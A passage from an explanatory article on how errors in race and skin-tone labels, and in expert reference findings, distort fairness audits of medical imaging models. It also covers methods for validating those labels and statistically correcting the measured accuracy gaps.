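For most groups, the choice of label hardly changed the relative risk of complications. Black women had 1.82 times the risk of White women by birth certificate and 1.83 times by hospital record. Hospitals failed to identify over 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, but those they did identify had nearly the same complication rate as the whole group, so the risk relative to White women fell only from 1.35 by birth certificate to 1.29 by hospital record.

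American Indian and Alaska Native women were the exception. By birth certificate they had the same risk as White women. By hospital record their risk was 1.77 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.14 to 2.73, so an analyst who had only the hospital records would have reported a statistically significant disparity. (The paper's discussion describes this group's rate as underestimated in one place and overestimated in another, but its figures clearly show an overestimate.)

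The difference comes from very few women. Hospitals labelled 901 mothers as American Indian or Alaska Native, of whom about 227 identified that way, and 20 of the 901 had a complication. Only ten women who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native had a complication, so at least half of the 20 cases were women from other groups. Random mislabelling would have produced about 13 cases on average. The excess could be chance, or staff may have been more likely to mislabel women who were seriously ill.

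Merging categories can also hide a difference in these figures. If everyone who was neither White nor Black were labelled "other", as in the MIMIC records described above, that group's risk would be 1.20 times that of White women, even with the birth certificate labels. This would hide the higher figure of 1.35 for Asian and Pacific Islander women, because 87% of the merged group is Hispanic. Hospitals also labelled 21,424 mothers "other", while birth certificates put only 6,627 in that category, so at least two thirds of the mothers with the hospital label had a different category on their birth certificates.

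Results varied much more among individual hospitals than for the state as a whole. Among 97 hospitals with enough births in each group, the typical hospital identified 73.6% of its Hispanic mothers, but a quarter identified fewer than 58% and another quarter more than 85%. For Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, the middle half of hospitals ranged from 44% to 69%. At the 39 hospitals where Reid and colleagues could compare complication rates, the effect of the label on the rate for Hispanic women varied widely, and hospital records more often made the rate too low than too high. Some of that spread is chance, since a hospital needed only ten cases per group to qualify, but the researchers advise against using statewide accuracy to estimate accuracy at any one hospital.

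Most chest X-ray audits by race use data from one or two hospitals, so variation between hospitals matters more for them than the reassuring state averages. The Florida study probably also understates the problem because it left out 13,743 births to mothers who reported more than one race, a group whose race hospitals record poorly.

### Errors in the reference finding

An audit needs a group label for each image and an answer to treat as correct. That answer is usually a diagnosis or visible sign that an expert has recorded, and experts may make more errors for one group than for another.

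Redness is a likely example, because it shows up less on dark skin and can look purple or brown. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, looked for this problem in SkinCon, a dataset in which dermatologists marked 48 visible signs on 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k. Developers use such data to train models that name the signs behind a diagnosis, so a doctor can check the reasoning.

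The team removed near-duplicates, which left 1,176 photographs of light skin (types I and II) and 242 of dark skin (types V and VI). They then compared how often each sign was marked on light and dark skin with the same disease, so that differences in disease between the two groups wouldn't affect the result. The odds of a "redness" mark on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). For instance, if dermatologists marked redness on 60% of light-skinned patients with a given rash, they would mark it on about 20% of dark-skinned patients with it.

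Small raised bumps and scaling, two signs that don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference. The odds ratio was 0.14 when Centaur Labs' skin type labels replaced Scale AI's, so errors in those labels are unlikely to explain the result.

The odds of annotators marking darkened patches were about six times as high on dark skin, and the odds for lightened patches were four to five times as high. Li and colleagues think those differences may be partly real, since inflammation more often leaves pigment changes on darker skin. They consider poor visibility the most plausible reason for the missing redness, but couldn't confirm it. They checked whether captions by other dermatologists mentioned redness more often on dark skin in photographs that SkinCon marked as having none. Only 109 images were suitable, and the result was compatible with a difference in either direction. The caption writers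 had also worked from the photographs, so they could have missed the same redness. The audit therefore shows which signs have a suspicious pattern, but doesn't identify any individual mark as wrong.

A model trained on these marks learned the pattern, although it was not given the patients' skin types. On photographs not used in training, its odds ratio for redness was 0.25. When the team adjusted the model's threshold so that it marked redness as often as the annotators had, the ratio was 0.17, the same as theirs.

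Better group labels can't solve this problem. Suppose 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients have the same rash, and 60 in each group truly have redness. Annotators mark redness in all 60 of the light-skinned patients who have it but in only 20 of the 60 dark-skinned patients, which corresponds to SkinCon's odds ratio. The next table shows two models' scores on the dark-skinned patients, all of whom have the correct skin type label.

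| Model | Measured accuracy on dark skin | True accuracy on dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the annotators' omissions | 100% | 60% |
| Finds redness in all 60 patients | 60% | 100% |

If both models are perfect on light skin, the audit finds no gap between light and dark skin for the model that misses two thirds of the redness on dark skin, and a 40-point gap for the model that misses none. More accurate skin type labels would only make the auditor more confident in this wrong result. They would help show that annotators label redness differently in the two groups, but correcting the reference labels requires new evidence about the patients, such as an in-person examination.

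Software that searches for labelling errors didn't help much either. Li and colleagues tested whether three such tools could find photographs that had no "redness" mark but whose captions mentioned redness. The AUCs were 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, while guessing from how common redness is in each disease scored 0.72. One tool tended to make matters worse, because it flagged "redness present" marks three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "redness absent" marks about half as often. These tools flag labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, and this model had learned to reproduce the omissions.

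Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, use a small invented dataset to show that errors in reference labels can make a model appear to meet a fairness requirement when it doesn't. One group's reference labels are all correct, and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. They require the model to detect the same share of positive cases in both groups. It detects 50% in each group when judged by the recorded labels, but when judged by the true labels it detects 50% in the group with correct labels and 67% in the other.

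Label errors can also distort measured fairness when the reference is an outline drawn around a lesion or an organ. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, tested this on 30,000 face photographs, because they could treat the original outlines as correct. They shrank the outlines for some of the women, trained a model on the altered set and measured how well its outlines overlapped with the reference in each sex. When they raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap between the sexes fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the original ones.

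In dermoscopic images that several people had outlined, a model's confident predictions conflicted with the human outlines about twice as much for darker estimated skin tones (27.2%) as for lighter ones (13.9%). This could mean that annotators draw worse outlines on darker skin, but lesions there may also be harder for the model to trace. Skin tone was estimated from the images themselves, so some images in the darker group may just be badly lit.

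Reference errors don't always vary by group. In many chest X-ray datasets, a program assigns the reference label from the radiologist's report. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that such a program had labelled "No Finding". The label was right only 64.1% of the time, but its accuracy didn't differ significantly between ethnic groups or between the sexes. It did vary with age and was lowest for the oldest patients, for whom the classifiers also performed worst. The radiologist saw only the text of the reports, so this check could not have shown whether the doctors who wrote them had overlooked disease more often in one group.

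## Checking labels before using them

Cowden and colleagues point out that best-practice guidance on health disparities calls for validating race data before using it in any analysis. Many fairness tests of imaging models omit this validation. It has five steps, and a team can do most of it with a few hundred images.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the label and trace its origin | A record of who assigned it, from what evidence and when |
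| 2. Re-rate a sample | Several new independent ratings per image |
| 3. Compare the sample with the best available reference | For each sampled patient, whether the label was right |
| 4. Estimate the label error matrix | The share of each label's patients who belong to each true group, with margins of error |
| 5. Look for dependent errors | The conditions under which labels fail more often, and the model's accuracy on mislabelled patients |

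### Origin of the label

The team needs to decide what a label should record before they can judge whether it is wrong. They should base that decision on the fault they suspect in the model, and write it down before looking at any results.

The people who enter the labels often know best how it is done. A member of Cowden's team interviewed registration staff in Kansas City and learned that the names of the race fields confused both staff and families. Staff also didn't always ask the "Nationality" question, because the software let them skip it. A researcher with only the data couldn't tell whether a blank field meant that the family had declined to answer or that nobody had asked.

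For skin colour, the record should cover the raters' training and country, what they could see (a whole face or a patch of skin), the number of ratings per image and the rule for combining them. "Crowdsourced skin types" is too vague a description even for Fitzpatrick 17k alone, because this collection of 16,577 atlas photographs has two sets of such labels. The Scale AI labels are typically based on four ratings per image from annotators who had not passed a qualifying test, while the Centaur Labs labels are typically based on 9 to 20 ratings from annotators who had.

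The dates of the label and the image matter too. A hospital may have recorded a patient's race years before or after the scan, and a colorimeter reading taken in March may not match a photograph taken in August.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample of images to re-rate contains too few people from rare groups. Scale AI labelled 635 of the Fitzpatrick 17k images type VI, so 500 random images would include about 19 of them. Drawing a fixed number from each label is better. If 64% of the images labelled "dark" really show dark skin, re-rating 100 of them gives that share to within about 9 percentage points. The margin is 19 points with 25 images and 5 points with 400.

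Groh and colleagues sent dermatologists 140 images, 20 from each of Scale AI's six types and 20 that it had marked "not applicable". The two crowds differed by more than one type on half of these images, but on only 9% of all the images that both had typed. Any overall figure from a sample like this needs weighting. If, for example, the dermatologists confirmed 30% of the labels on the disputed images and 55% on the rest, the plain average would be 42.5%, but the rate for the whole dataset would be 0.91 × 55% + 0.09 × 30%, or about 53%.

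The new raters shouldn't see the existing label, each other's answers or the model's prediction, since any of these could sway them. Groh's dermatologists reviewed the disputed images without seeing how the crowds had voted. Schumann and colleagues also mixed their photographs of 19 human models into a much larger set of similar pictures, so that annotators wouldn't recognise a face and repeat their earlier answer.

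### How many raters to use

The formula given earlier for the ICC of several raters' average is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. It also works backwards. If the average of k ratings has reliability R (its ICC), the reliability r of a single rating is:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

For the three annotators in the San Francisco hospital study by Cu and colleagues, whose average had an ICC of 0.66 on FST, this gives 0.66 / (3 − 2 × 0.66), or about 0.39 for one annotator. The number of raters needed to reach a target reliability T is:

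k = T × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − T))

For a target of 0.8 this gives 6.2, so the team would need seven raters.

Even when averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.8, an auditor who uses them to split a dataset into a lighter and a darker half can put people in the wrong half. The next table shows how many, assuming that true shades and rating errors both follow a bell curve.

| Raters per image | Reliability | People in the wrong half |
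|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 20% |
| 7 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 14 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 25 | 0.94 | 8% |

A pilot with three raters is too small to determine how many to hire, because the formula depends on the ICC and the pilot's estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ICC of 0.66 ran from 0.02 to 0.87. Reaching 0.8 would take two raters at the upper end of that interval and 588 at the lower end.

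Schumann and colleagues used the same formula to plan ratings on the Monk scale. They concluded that one rater in each of five world regions is probably enough for well-lit photographs, and that poorly lit ones need two per region, ten in all. A team with a small budget could buy the second set of ratings only for the poorly lit photographs. Weir and colleagues recommend at least two raters for any visual scale, which is a low minimum if a single rating is as unreliable as it was in San Francisco.

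Adding raters can't remove an error that all raters share, such as picking too dark a shade for Black faces, and it doesn't help if the scale measures the wrong thing.

### Comparing with a reference

Labels for physical skin colour are checked against an instrument reading of the same skin. Weir and colleagues advise taking each reading three times, without pressing on the skin, at sites that get sun and sites that don't. For ratings by eye, they suggest artificial light close to daylight, with a colour temperature of 5,000 to 6,500 kelvin. They also suggest including a colour calibration card in each photograph so that later users can correct the colours.

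All of this requires access to the patients. A hospital building a dataset can measure a few hundred of them, but someone who has downloaded an anonymous archive can't measure any. They can only collect more ratings of the images, which measures agreement between raters rather than the accuracy of the labels.

For race, the reference is the patient's own answer, and the Kansas City study is a workable model for collecting it. Three surveyors approached families in four clinical settings over four months, and caregivers of 561 of the 601 patients completed the survey. The team then matched the answers to hospital records by record number. Registration staff didn't know that families might be surveyed later, so they had no reason to take extra care. The team recruited extra families in outpatient clinics to include more who preferred a language other than English, so the sample wasn't random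 and the overall agreement rate may differ from the rate for all the hospital's patients.

Surveyors should first ask the same question as the hospital, with the same categories, and then ask for more detail. Otherwise a mismatch caused by different questions looks like a clerk's error.

### Estimating the error matrix

A label can have a high overall agreement rate and still miss most of the people it should identify. Cowden and colleagues compared records with a survey to check whether the records correctly showed which children were White in combination with another identity. The two sources agreed for 84.4% of children, but the records identified only 33.0% of the children in that group. Most of the agreement came from children outside the group. The results of a label check should therefore be presented as a full matrix, with a row for every label.

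Checking a sample from each label group gives the predictive values directly, but calculating sensitivity requires scaling the results up to the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 500 images labelled "dark" and 9,500 labelled "light". A team checks 200 of each and finds that 150 of the "dark" images and 6 of the "light" ones show dark skin. Scaled up, this gives 375 images of dark skin labelled "dark" (75% of 500) and 285 labelled "light" (3% of 9,500), so sensitivity is 375 out of 660, or 57%. The unscaled counts would wrongly give 150 out of 156, or 96%.

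Even that figure is imprecise because it depends on six images. The 95% interval for 6 out of 200 runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 38% to 78%. This uncertainty matters a great deal for estimating how many dark-skinned patients the dataset contains, but less for measuring an accuracy gap, which usually depends more on the predictive value of the "dark" label.

If images come from several hospitals or cameras, each source needs its own matrix, or at least enough sampled cases to show whether the sources differ. In the Florida maternity records, one hospital's error rates could be far from another's.

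### Looking for dependent errors

The team can test whether label errors are independent of the model's mistakes by comparing the model's accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled patients from the same true group. Suppose 200 sampled patients have dark skin according to the reference, and the dataset labels 150 of them correctly. The model's predictions are correct for 108 of those 150 (72%) and for 28 of the other 50 (56%). The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 32. A sample of 200 patients from one group is therefore barely large enough to detect a difference this big, and finding no difference in a smaller sample is weak evidence of independence.

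The team can then find out when labels are most often wrong by comparing error rates within each true group across lighting conditions, cameras, hospitals and diagnoses. It should choose these comparisons in advance, because at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance even when there is no real difference. If both the labels and the model are less accurate in dim pictures, the team can compare patient groups separately within dim and bright pictures to see how much of the model's accuracy gap between groups remains.

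Raters' confidence is also worth recording, but not as a reason to exclude ratings. Annotators in San Francisco scored their confidence in each rating from 1 to 5. After adjustment for the patient's own rating and the part of the face, their highest-confidence ratings were darker than their lowest-confidence ones by 1.7 shades on MST and 0.6 of a type on FST. Perhaps one annotator was more confident than the others and also tended to pick darker shades. Whatever the cause, excluding the low-confidence ratings would have made the patients' recorded skin tones darker.

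### Consensus rules

Many datasets publish one category per image, so someone has to combine several votes into one label. For Fitzpatrick 17k, Centaur Labs and Groh's team used a "dynamic consensus protocol", in which the number of votes depends on how much the annotators disagree.

Annotators qualified by matching reference labels on at least 40% of 25 images, and stayed qualified only while they matched at least 40% of their latest 50. The reference labels came from a dermatologist for the textbook photographs and from the crowd's own consensus for the rest. Voting on an image ended when one category had three more votes than any other. If that hadn't happened after 20 votes, the most common answer became the label.

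Annotators could also flag an image. Voting stopped after one flag for irrelevant or inappropriate content or two flags for a wrong label. Annotators reported 166 labels in Fitzpatrick 17k as wrong and 21 images as unsuitable. Groh and colleagues recommend expert review of the 1,365 images on which the two crowds differed by more than one skin type. These make up 9% of the images to which both crowds assigned a type.

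The 40% threshold is low. Groh and colleagues chose it because random guessing would match 16.7% of the time and Scale AI's consensus had matched the dermatologist's labels on 48% of images. But the dermatologist labelled 31% of the textbook photographs type II, so an annotator who always answered "II" would have nearly a one in four chance of qualifying on 25 such images, though the later checks would probably catch them. The threshold also favours annotators whose tendencies match those in the reference labels. If those labels come from the crowd's consensus, it could disqualify someone who judges skin colour better than the crowd.

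The lead-of-three rule needs fewer votes on easy images. If 90% of annotators see a photograph as type V and the rest see type VI, type V almost always wins, after about four votes. If the split is 60 to 40, voting takes about eight votes on average, and type V wins only 77% of the time. Two separate runs would then give different labels to about 35% of such images. The published label doesn't show how close the vote was, so datasets should include the vote counts.

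Expert review of large disagreements can also miss the images that matter most to a particular audit. Suppose an auditor compares types I to IV with types V and VI. The two crowds placed 1,153 images in different groups, but on 797 of these they differed by only one type, so the review would skip them. It would also cover 1,009 images that both crowds had placed in the same group. Reviewing the 1,153 images instead would take less work and be more useful for this audit.

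Experts can't resolve every dispute either, because dermatologists also disagree more on these images, and one dermatologist's label is often just another opinion. A review triggered by disagreement will also miss images on which both crowds made the same mistake.

### The cost of majority labels and exclusions

A majority label discards the minority's answers, even when they are consistent. If annotators split 60 to 40 between types V and VI on each of 100 photographs, the majority rule labels all 100 type V. Similarly, if four of five raters live in one country, their shared idea of a shade will nearly always determine the label. Schumann and colleagues recommend spreading raters across regions for this reason. They also suggest hiring raters from the region where a model will be used, if developers know it, though they say this idea needs more study.

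Some teams instead drop images whose labels are disputed. In Fitzpatrick 17k, the crowds' labels differed by more than one skin type on 1,365 images. The share of each skin type group removed by dropping these images would vary greatly depending on which crowd's labels the auditor kept.

| Type | Images lost, by Scale AI's labels | Images lost, by Centaur Labs' labels |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2.0% | 11.4% |
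| II | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| III | 17.4% | 6.0% |
| IV | 16.0% | 5.6% |
| V | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| VI | 10.8% | 6.8% |

The pattern flips because Scale AI usually gave the darker label when the crowds disagreed. Many disputed images are therefore in the middle and dark groups under Scale AI's labels but in the light groups under Centaur Labs' labels.

Dropping images with disputed labels changes the measured accuracy gap if those images are hard for the model. Suppose a model is right on 50% of disputed images in both skin colour groups, and on 72% of the other dark-skinned images and 85% of the other light-skinned ones. If 12% of the dark-skinned images and 2% of the light-skinned ones are disputed, the gap is 14.9 points with every image included and 13.0 points without the disputed ones. The model looks fairer because the auditor has removed more of its errors from the dark-skinned group. It is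 safer to report both results, with the number of images dropped from each group.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed an alternative that estimates each rater's error rates from the ratings alone, with no reference labels. It assumes that every image has one true group and that each rater has a fixed chance of giving each label to images from each group. It also assumes that, among images from the same true group, one rater's mistakes don't make another's more or less likely.

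The usual method of fitting the model starts with the majority label for each image. It treats those labels as provisionally true and calculates how often each rater gives each label to images in each group. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each image belongs to each group, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats the two calculations in turn until the numbers stop changing.

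The result can differ from the majority answer. Suppose 20% of patients have dark skin. Raters A and B each recognise half of the dark-skinned patients and wrongly label 5% of light-skinned patients as dark. Rater C recognises 60% of dark-skinned patients and wrongly labels only 0.5% of light-skinned patients as dark. If C labels a photograph "dark" and the others label it "light", the result can still be "dark", because C so rarely gives that label to light-skinned patients.

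If the skin is dark: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0300

If the skin is light: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.0036

The probability that the skin is dark is 0.0300 / 0.0336, or 89%, despite the two votes for "light".

Ratings alone can be enough to estimate how often each rater is wrong. Three raters sorting patients into two groups can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. These are just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns, which are the share of dark-skinned patients and two error rates for each rater, provided the raters do better than chance. Two raters are not enough, because they give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. With six skin types, each rater has 30 error rates to estimate, so a crowd worker who has rated only 40 images provides very little information about them.

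The model fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 100 of dark-skinned patients and 900 of light-skinned ones. All three raters label 90 dimly lit, light-skinned patients as dark but make no other errors, so they agree on "dark" for 190 photographs and "light" for 810. The model would estimate that 19% of the patients have dark skin and that all three raters are perfect, even though only 53% of the "dark" labels are right. Flawless raters would produce the same ratings for a dataset with 190 dark-skinned patients, so no analysis of the ratings alone could distinguish the two cases.

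A bias shared by only some of the raters can be worse, because the Dawid–Skene model may give those raters more weight. In San Francisco, two annotators agreed fairly well and the third differed from both. The model would probably give the third less weight, though that annotator may have been the most accurate. Even 50 colorimeter readings would be a better guide to who was accurate. The model is useful for spotting careless raters and weighting votes, but it can't replace comparing the labels with a reference.

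### Reporting standards and regulators' advice

In 2021, a working group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration published CLEAR Derm, a checklist for papers on image-based AI in dermatology. Groh and colleagues note that its items include skin type annotations. Reporting these annotations is better than omitting them, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked them. Readers also need the five outputs listed at the start of this section. Weir and colleagues suggest publishing each patient's skin tone data, with identifying details removed, so that others can repeat the analysis.

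The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives more detailed official advice, although for a device that doesn't use images. Its draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) covers how to test whether these blood-oxygen monitors work equally well on all skin colours. It recommends that manufacturers test at least 150 healthy adults and label each person's forehead skin colour in two ways, with an MST shade chosen by eye and an ITA measured with a colorimeter. At least a quarter of the participants should be in each of three bands, MST 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. At least half of those in the darkest band should also have an ITA of −50° or below.

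Without that last condition, a manufacturer could fill the darkest band mostly with people whose skin isn't very dark, because the median ITA at shade 8 was −44° in the San Francisco measurements by Lipnick and colleagues.

A device should then pass two fairness tests. In the first, the average error in its readings should differ between any two MST bands by less than 3.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is 70% to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher. The second applies the same limits to the change in error over 100° of ITA, with ITA measured where the sensor touches the skin. A careless rater could distort the MST test and a faulty colorimeter the ITA test, but neither would affect both. Developers of image datasets could use the same design when the patients are available to measure.

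FDA also recommends recording self-reported race and ethnicity separately, because the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale is not a proxy for them. It recommends that manufacturers submit their rating protocol and keep every enrolled participant in the analysis, even those with missing or invalid readings. Keeping all participants prevents the same kind of selective loss that dropping disputed images causes.

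The draft's recommendations for assigning shades set no minimum number of raters. The draft also describes MST as having high inter-rater reliability based on Schumann's study, in which people rated photographs. Finally, it advises leaving out people with uneven skin tone on the forehead or under the sensor. These people are the hardest to label, but hospitals will still use the device on them.

FDA's guidance on pulse oximeters is still not final. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it only among the documents "under construction". It has since moved up slightly to a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means FDA will publish the final version if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A separate guidance on AI-enabled devices, also in draft since January 2025, is in the top tier.

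Final guidance wouldn't oblige manufacturers to do any of this, since FDA's guidance documents are recommendations. In 2013, the agency had already recommended testing oximeters on diverse skin tones. According to Sleep Review, a team led by Johns Hopkins researchers searched FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries don't mention, but buyers couldn't tell from the summaries.

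## Correcting fairness estimates for label error

A team that has checked a sample of its labels can use the results to correct the accuracy gap it measured. Correction methods differ mainly in what they assume about the patients with wrong labels. Two hypothetical tests from earlier are useful for comparing these methods because the true gap is known in both. In the first, label errors are independent of the model's mistakes. The model is 15 points less accurate on dark skin, but the measured gap is 9.3 points. In the second, glare makes dark skin look light and also confuses the model. The model is 4 points less accurate on dark skin, but seems to be 10 points more accurate.

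### Matrix correction

In the first test, 64% of the patients labelled dark have dark skin, and the model is right on 75.4% of everyone with that label. Of the patients labelled light, 2.3% have dark skin, and the model is right on 84.7%. If D is the true accuracy on dark skin and L the true accuracy on light skin, then:

0.64 × D + 0.36 × L = 75.4%

0.023 × D + 0.977 × L = 84.7%

The only solution is D = 70% and L = 85%, which restores the gap of 15 points. With more groups there is one equation per label, and a computer solves them together by inverting the label error matrix:

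true accuracies = inverse of the label error matrix × measured accuracies

With two groups there is a shortcut, which is to divide the measured gap by the shrinkage factor (here 9.3 / 0.617).

Epidemiologists have made this kind of correction for decades. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* credits the matrix method to Barron in 1977 and the more direct inverse matrix method to Marshall in 1990. Barron's method starts from a label's sensitivity and specificity, and Marshall's from its predictive values, as above. Predictive values depend on the mix of patients, so a team shouldn't borrow them from another dataset. For example, in a dataset where half the patients had dark skin, the same raters would have predictive values of 94% and 83%, and using those values here would correct the 9.3 points to only 12.1.

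Borrowed sensitivity and specificity are safer, but they can still give impossible results. Suppose a team assumes a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 4% of its images have a "dark" label. Raters with that specificity would label about 5% of light-skinned patients dark, so the method estimates that −1.3% of patients have dark skin. The raters must have been more careful with this dataset than with the one that supplied the error rates.

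Correction also magnifies chance error. With 20,000 patients, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.90 points. Dividing the gap by 0.617 raises its standard error to 1.46 points, even if the matrix is known exactly. The corrected gap is then 15.0 points, with a 95% margin of error of 2.9 points. Since the gap and its margin grow in proportion, correction can't make an inconclusive result significant. With 500 patients, for example, the corrected gap would still be inconclusive, at 15 points with a margin of 18.

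In practice, the matrix is also an estimate. If it comes from rechecking 200 patients with each label, the margin grows from 2.9 to 3.3 points. Such margins are easy to get wrong. In *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, Burstyn and Luta (2025) recalculated a published correction for errors in self-reported night work and got the same corrected estimate, but a wider interval than the original study reported.

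The method assumes independent label error, which does not hold in the glare example. Everyone labelled dark in that example has dark skin, and five in six of those labelled light have light skin, so the shrinkage factor is 0.83. The correction increases the apparent advantage for dark-skinned patients from 10 points to 12, which is further from the truth.

The Florida birth records allow a partial test on real data because they contain both hospital labels and mothers' own answers. Suppose an analyst corrected the hospital complication rates using only the labels' predictive values and the assumption that mislabelled women had the same complication rate as White women. For Asian and Pacific Islander mothers, the corrected rate would be 1.68%, almost exactly the 1.67% found with birth certificates. For American Indian and Alaska Native mothers, it would be 5.1%, much further from the birth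 certificate figure of 1.24% than the uncorrected 2.22% was, because the women wrongly given that label had a higher complication rate than White women.

### Instability with six skin types

Matrix correction becomes much less stable when neighbouring categories overlap. The two crowds' labels for 15,230 atlas photographs illustrate this, with Centaur Labs' label again treated as the true type and Scale AI's as the dataset label. Suppose a model's accuracy falls steadily from 90% on type I to 70% on type VI, and the test set is a random tenth of the photographs. The table gives the standard error of each type's accuracy, assuming the matrix is known exactly.

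| Skin type | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
| II | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| III | 2.1 | 14 |
| IV | 2.4 | 20 |
| V | 3.5 | 19 |
| VI | 5.6 | 16 |

Type IV shows why this happens. Scale AI's labels III and IV cover similar mixtures of true types, so their measured accuracies are similar too, and the correction has to exaggerate the small difference between them:

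corrected IV = 6.0 × IV − 5.6 × III + 3.1 × II − 1.6 × V − 1.1 × I + 0.2 × VI

where the types on the right stand for measured accuracies. If luck raises the measured accuracy for type IV by 1 point, the corrected figure rises by 6. In about one test set in seven, it would come out above 100%.

Celis and colleagues require that more than half of every group be labelled correctly, which guarantees that a matrix has an inverse. The crowds' matrix doesn't meet this condition but still has an inverse, though a poor one to use. Celis and colleagues measure the noise in a matrix by adding up the absolute values in each row of its inverse and taking the largest total. This measure is 2.2 for the two-group skin example and 17.7 for the six skin types.

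With the types merged into three groups (I–II, III–IV and V–VI), the correction raises the standard error for the darkest group only from 3 points to 5. But independence is harder to defend with broad groups, because raters mostly misclassify patients near the boundaries.

### Validation samples

A team with trusted labels for some of its patients does not need to assume that label errors are independent of model errors. It can compare the trusted labels with the dataset's labels to estimate label error rates separately for patients the model got right and patients it got wrong, then apply each set of rates to the remaining patients of the same kind.

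In the glare example, the model is right on 420 of the 600 patients labelled light and wrong on 180. Rechecking a sample from each group would show that about 9.5% of the patients it got right and 33% of those it got wrong have dark skin, or about 40 and 60 patients. All 400 patients labelled dark have dark skin, and the model is right on 320 of them. In total, it is right on 360 of the 500 dark-skinned patients (72%) and 380 of the 500 light-skinned patients (76%). This recovers the true 4-point gap, which matrix correction had reversed and enlarged.

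*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) derives a general form of this correction, with a separate error matrix for each prediction the model can make. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2021) explains why a single matrix can mislead. Suppose members of group A tend to score higher than members of group B, and an employer shortlists the highest scorers among the applicants labelled B. Many of those shortlisted will be mislabelled members of A, even if the B label is usually right, because the label is least often correct among high scorers.

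Dropping the assumption of independence makes the estimate less precise. In the first skin example, suppose a team rechecks 400 of the 20,000 patients. With matrix correction, the margin on the 15-point gap is 3.3 points. If the team instead rechecks 100 patients for each of the four combinations of label and model result, and estimates a separate predictive value for each combination, the margin is 8.6 points. Reducing that margin to 3.3 points would take several thousand rechecked patients. The method is still more precise than measuring the gap on 400 randomly chosen patients alone, which would give a margin of about 15 points, because it also uses the patients without trusted labels.

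The rechecked patients must be representative of the others with the same label and model result. If a team rechecked only clear photographs in the glare example, every label would prove correct, and the false 10-point advantage would remain. Relying on volunteers can cause the same problem. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures fairness by race. About 6% of its US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey. The team tried to correct statistically for who had answered. The estimates pointed in the right direction, but their size was hard to calibrate. Hospital patients who agree to a colorimeter reading or a survey about race may be just as unrepresentative.

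### Probabilistic labels

Instead of turning raters' votes into a majority label, a team can treat them as probabilities. If three of five raters choose type V and two choose type VI, the image counts as 0.6 of an image in group V and 0.4 of one in group VI. The accuracy for a group is then a weighted average:

group accuracy = sum of the group's weights for images the model got right / sum of the group's weights for all images

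Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed this estimator for lenders, who in the United States often can't ask applicants their race and guess it from surname and address. (Their printed formula uses one group's probability for both groups, which is evidently a misprint.) They also worked out its error:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = −(average covariance between group membership and being right) / share of people in the group

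The covariance is calculated among people with the same evidence, such as the same votes or the same address, and then averaged. The estimator is therefore unbiased if, among images with the same votes, the model is equally accurate for each true group.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the condition with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer one and 30% of the poorer one. If a lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. Labelling each person with the neighbourhood's majority group gives a gap of 100 points. Weighting gives the correct 40, because race makes no difference to approval within a neighbourhood. In their second example, the lender slightly favours group B within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but majority labels give 46 and weighting gives 18. On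 about 17 million real mortgage applications, majority labels exaggerated the racial gaps and weighting understated them.

Weighting assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to true group among patients with the same label, whereas independent label error means that the mistakes are unrelated to the label among patients in the same true group. Both conditions can't hold if labels are imperfect in both directions and the true gap isn't zero. In the first skin example, label errors are independent, so weighting is the wrong method. Weighting each patient by the label's predictive values gives a gap of 6.9 points, which is further from the true gap of 15 than the uncorrected 9.3.

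Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. They used models that predict whether defendants will reoffend and whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and measured the gap between groups in how often each model gave a positive prediction. They guessed the defendants' race from their names, and the photographed people's sex with a classifier to which they added random errors. The next table gives the error in each estimate as a percentage of the true gap.

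| Data and accuracy of the group labels | No correction | Weighting | One matrix | Separate matrices |
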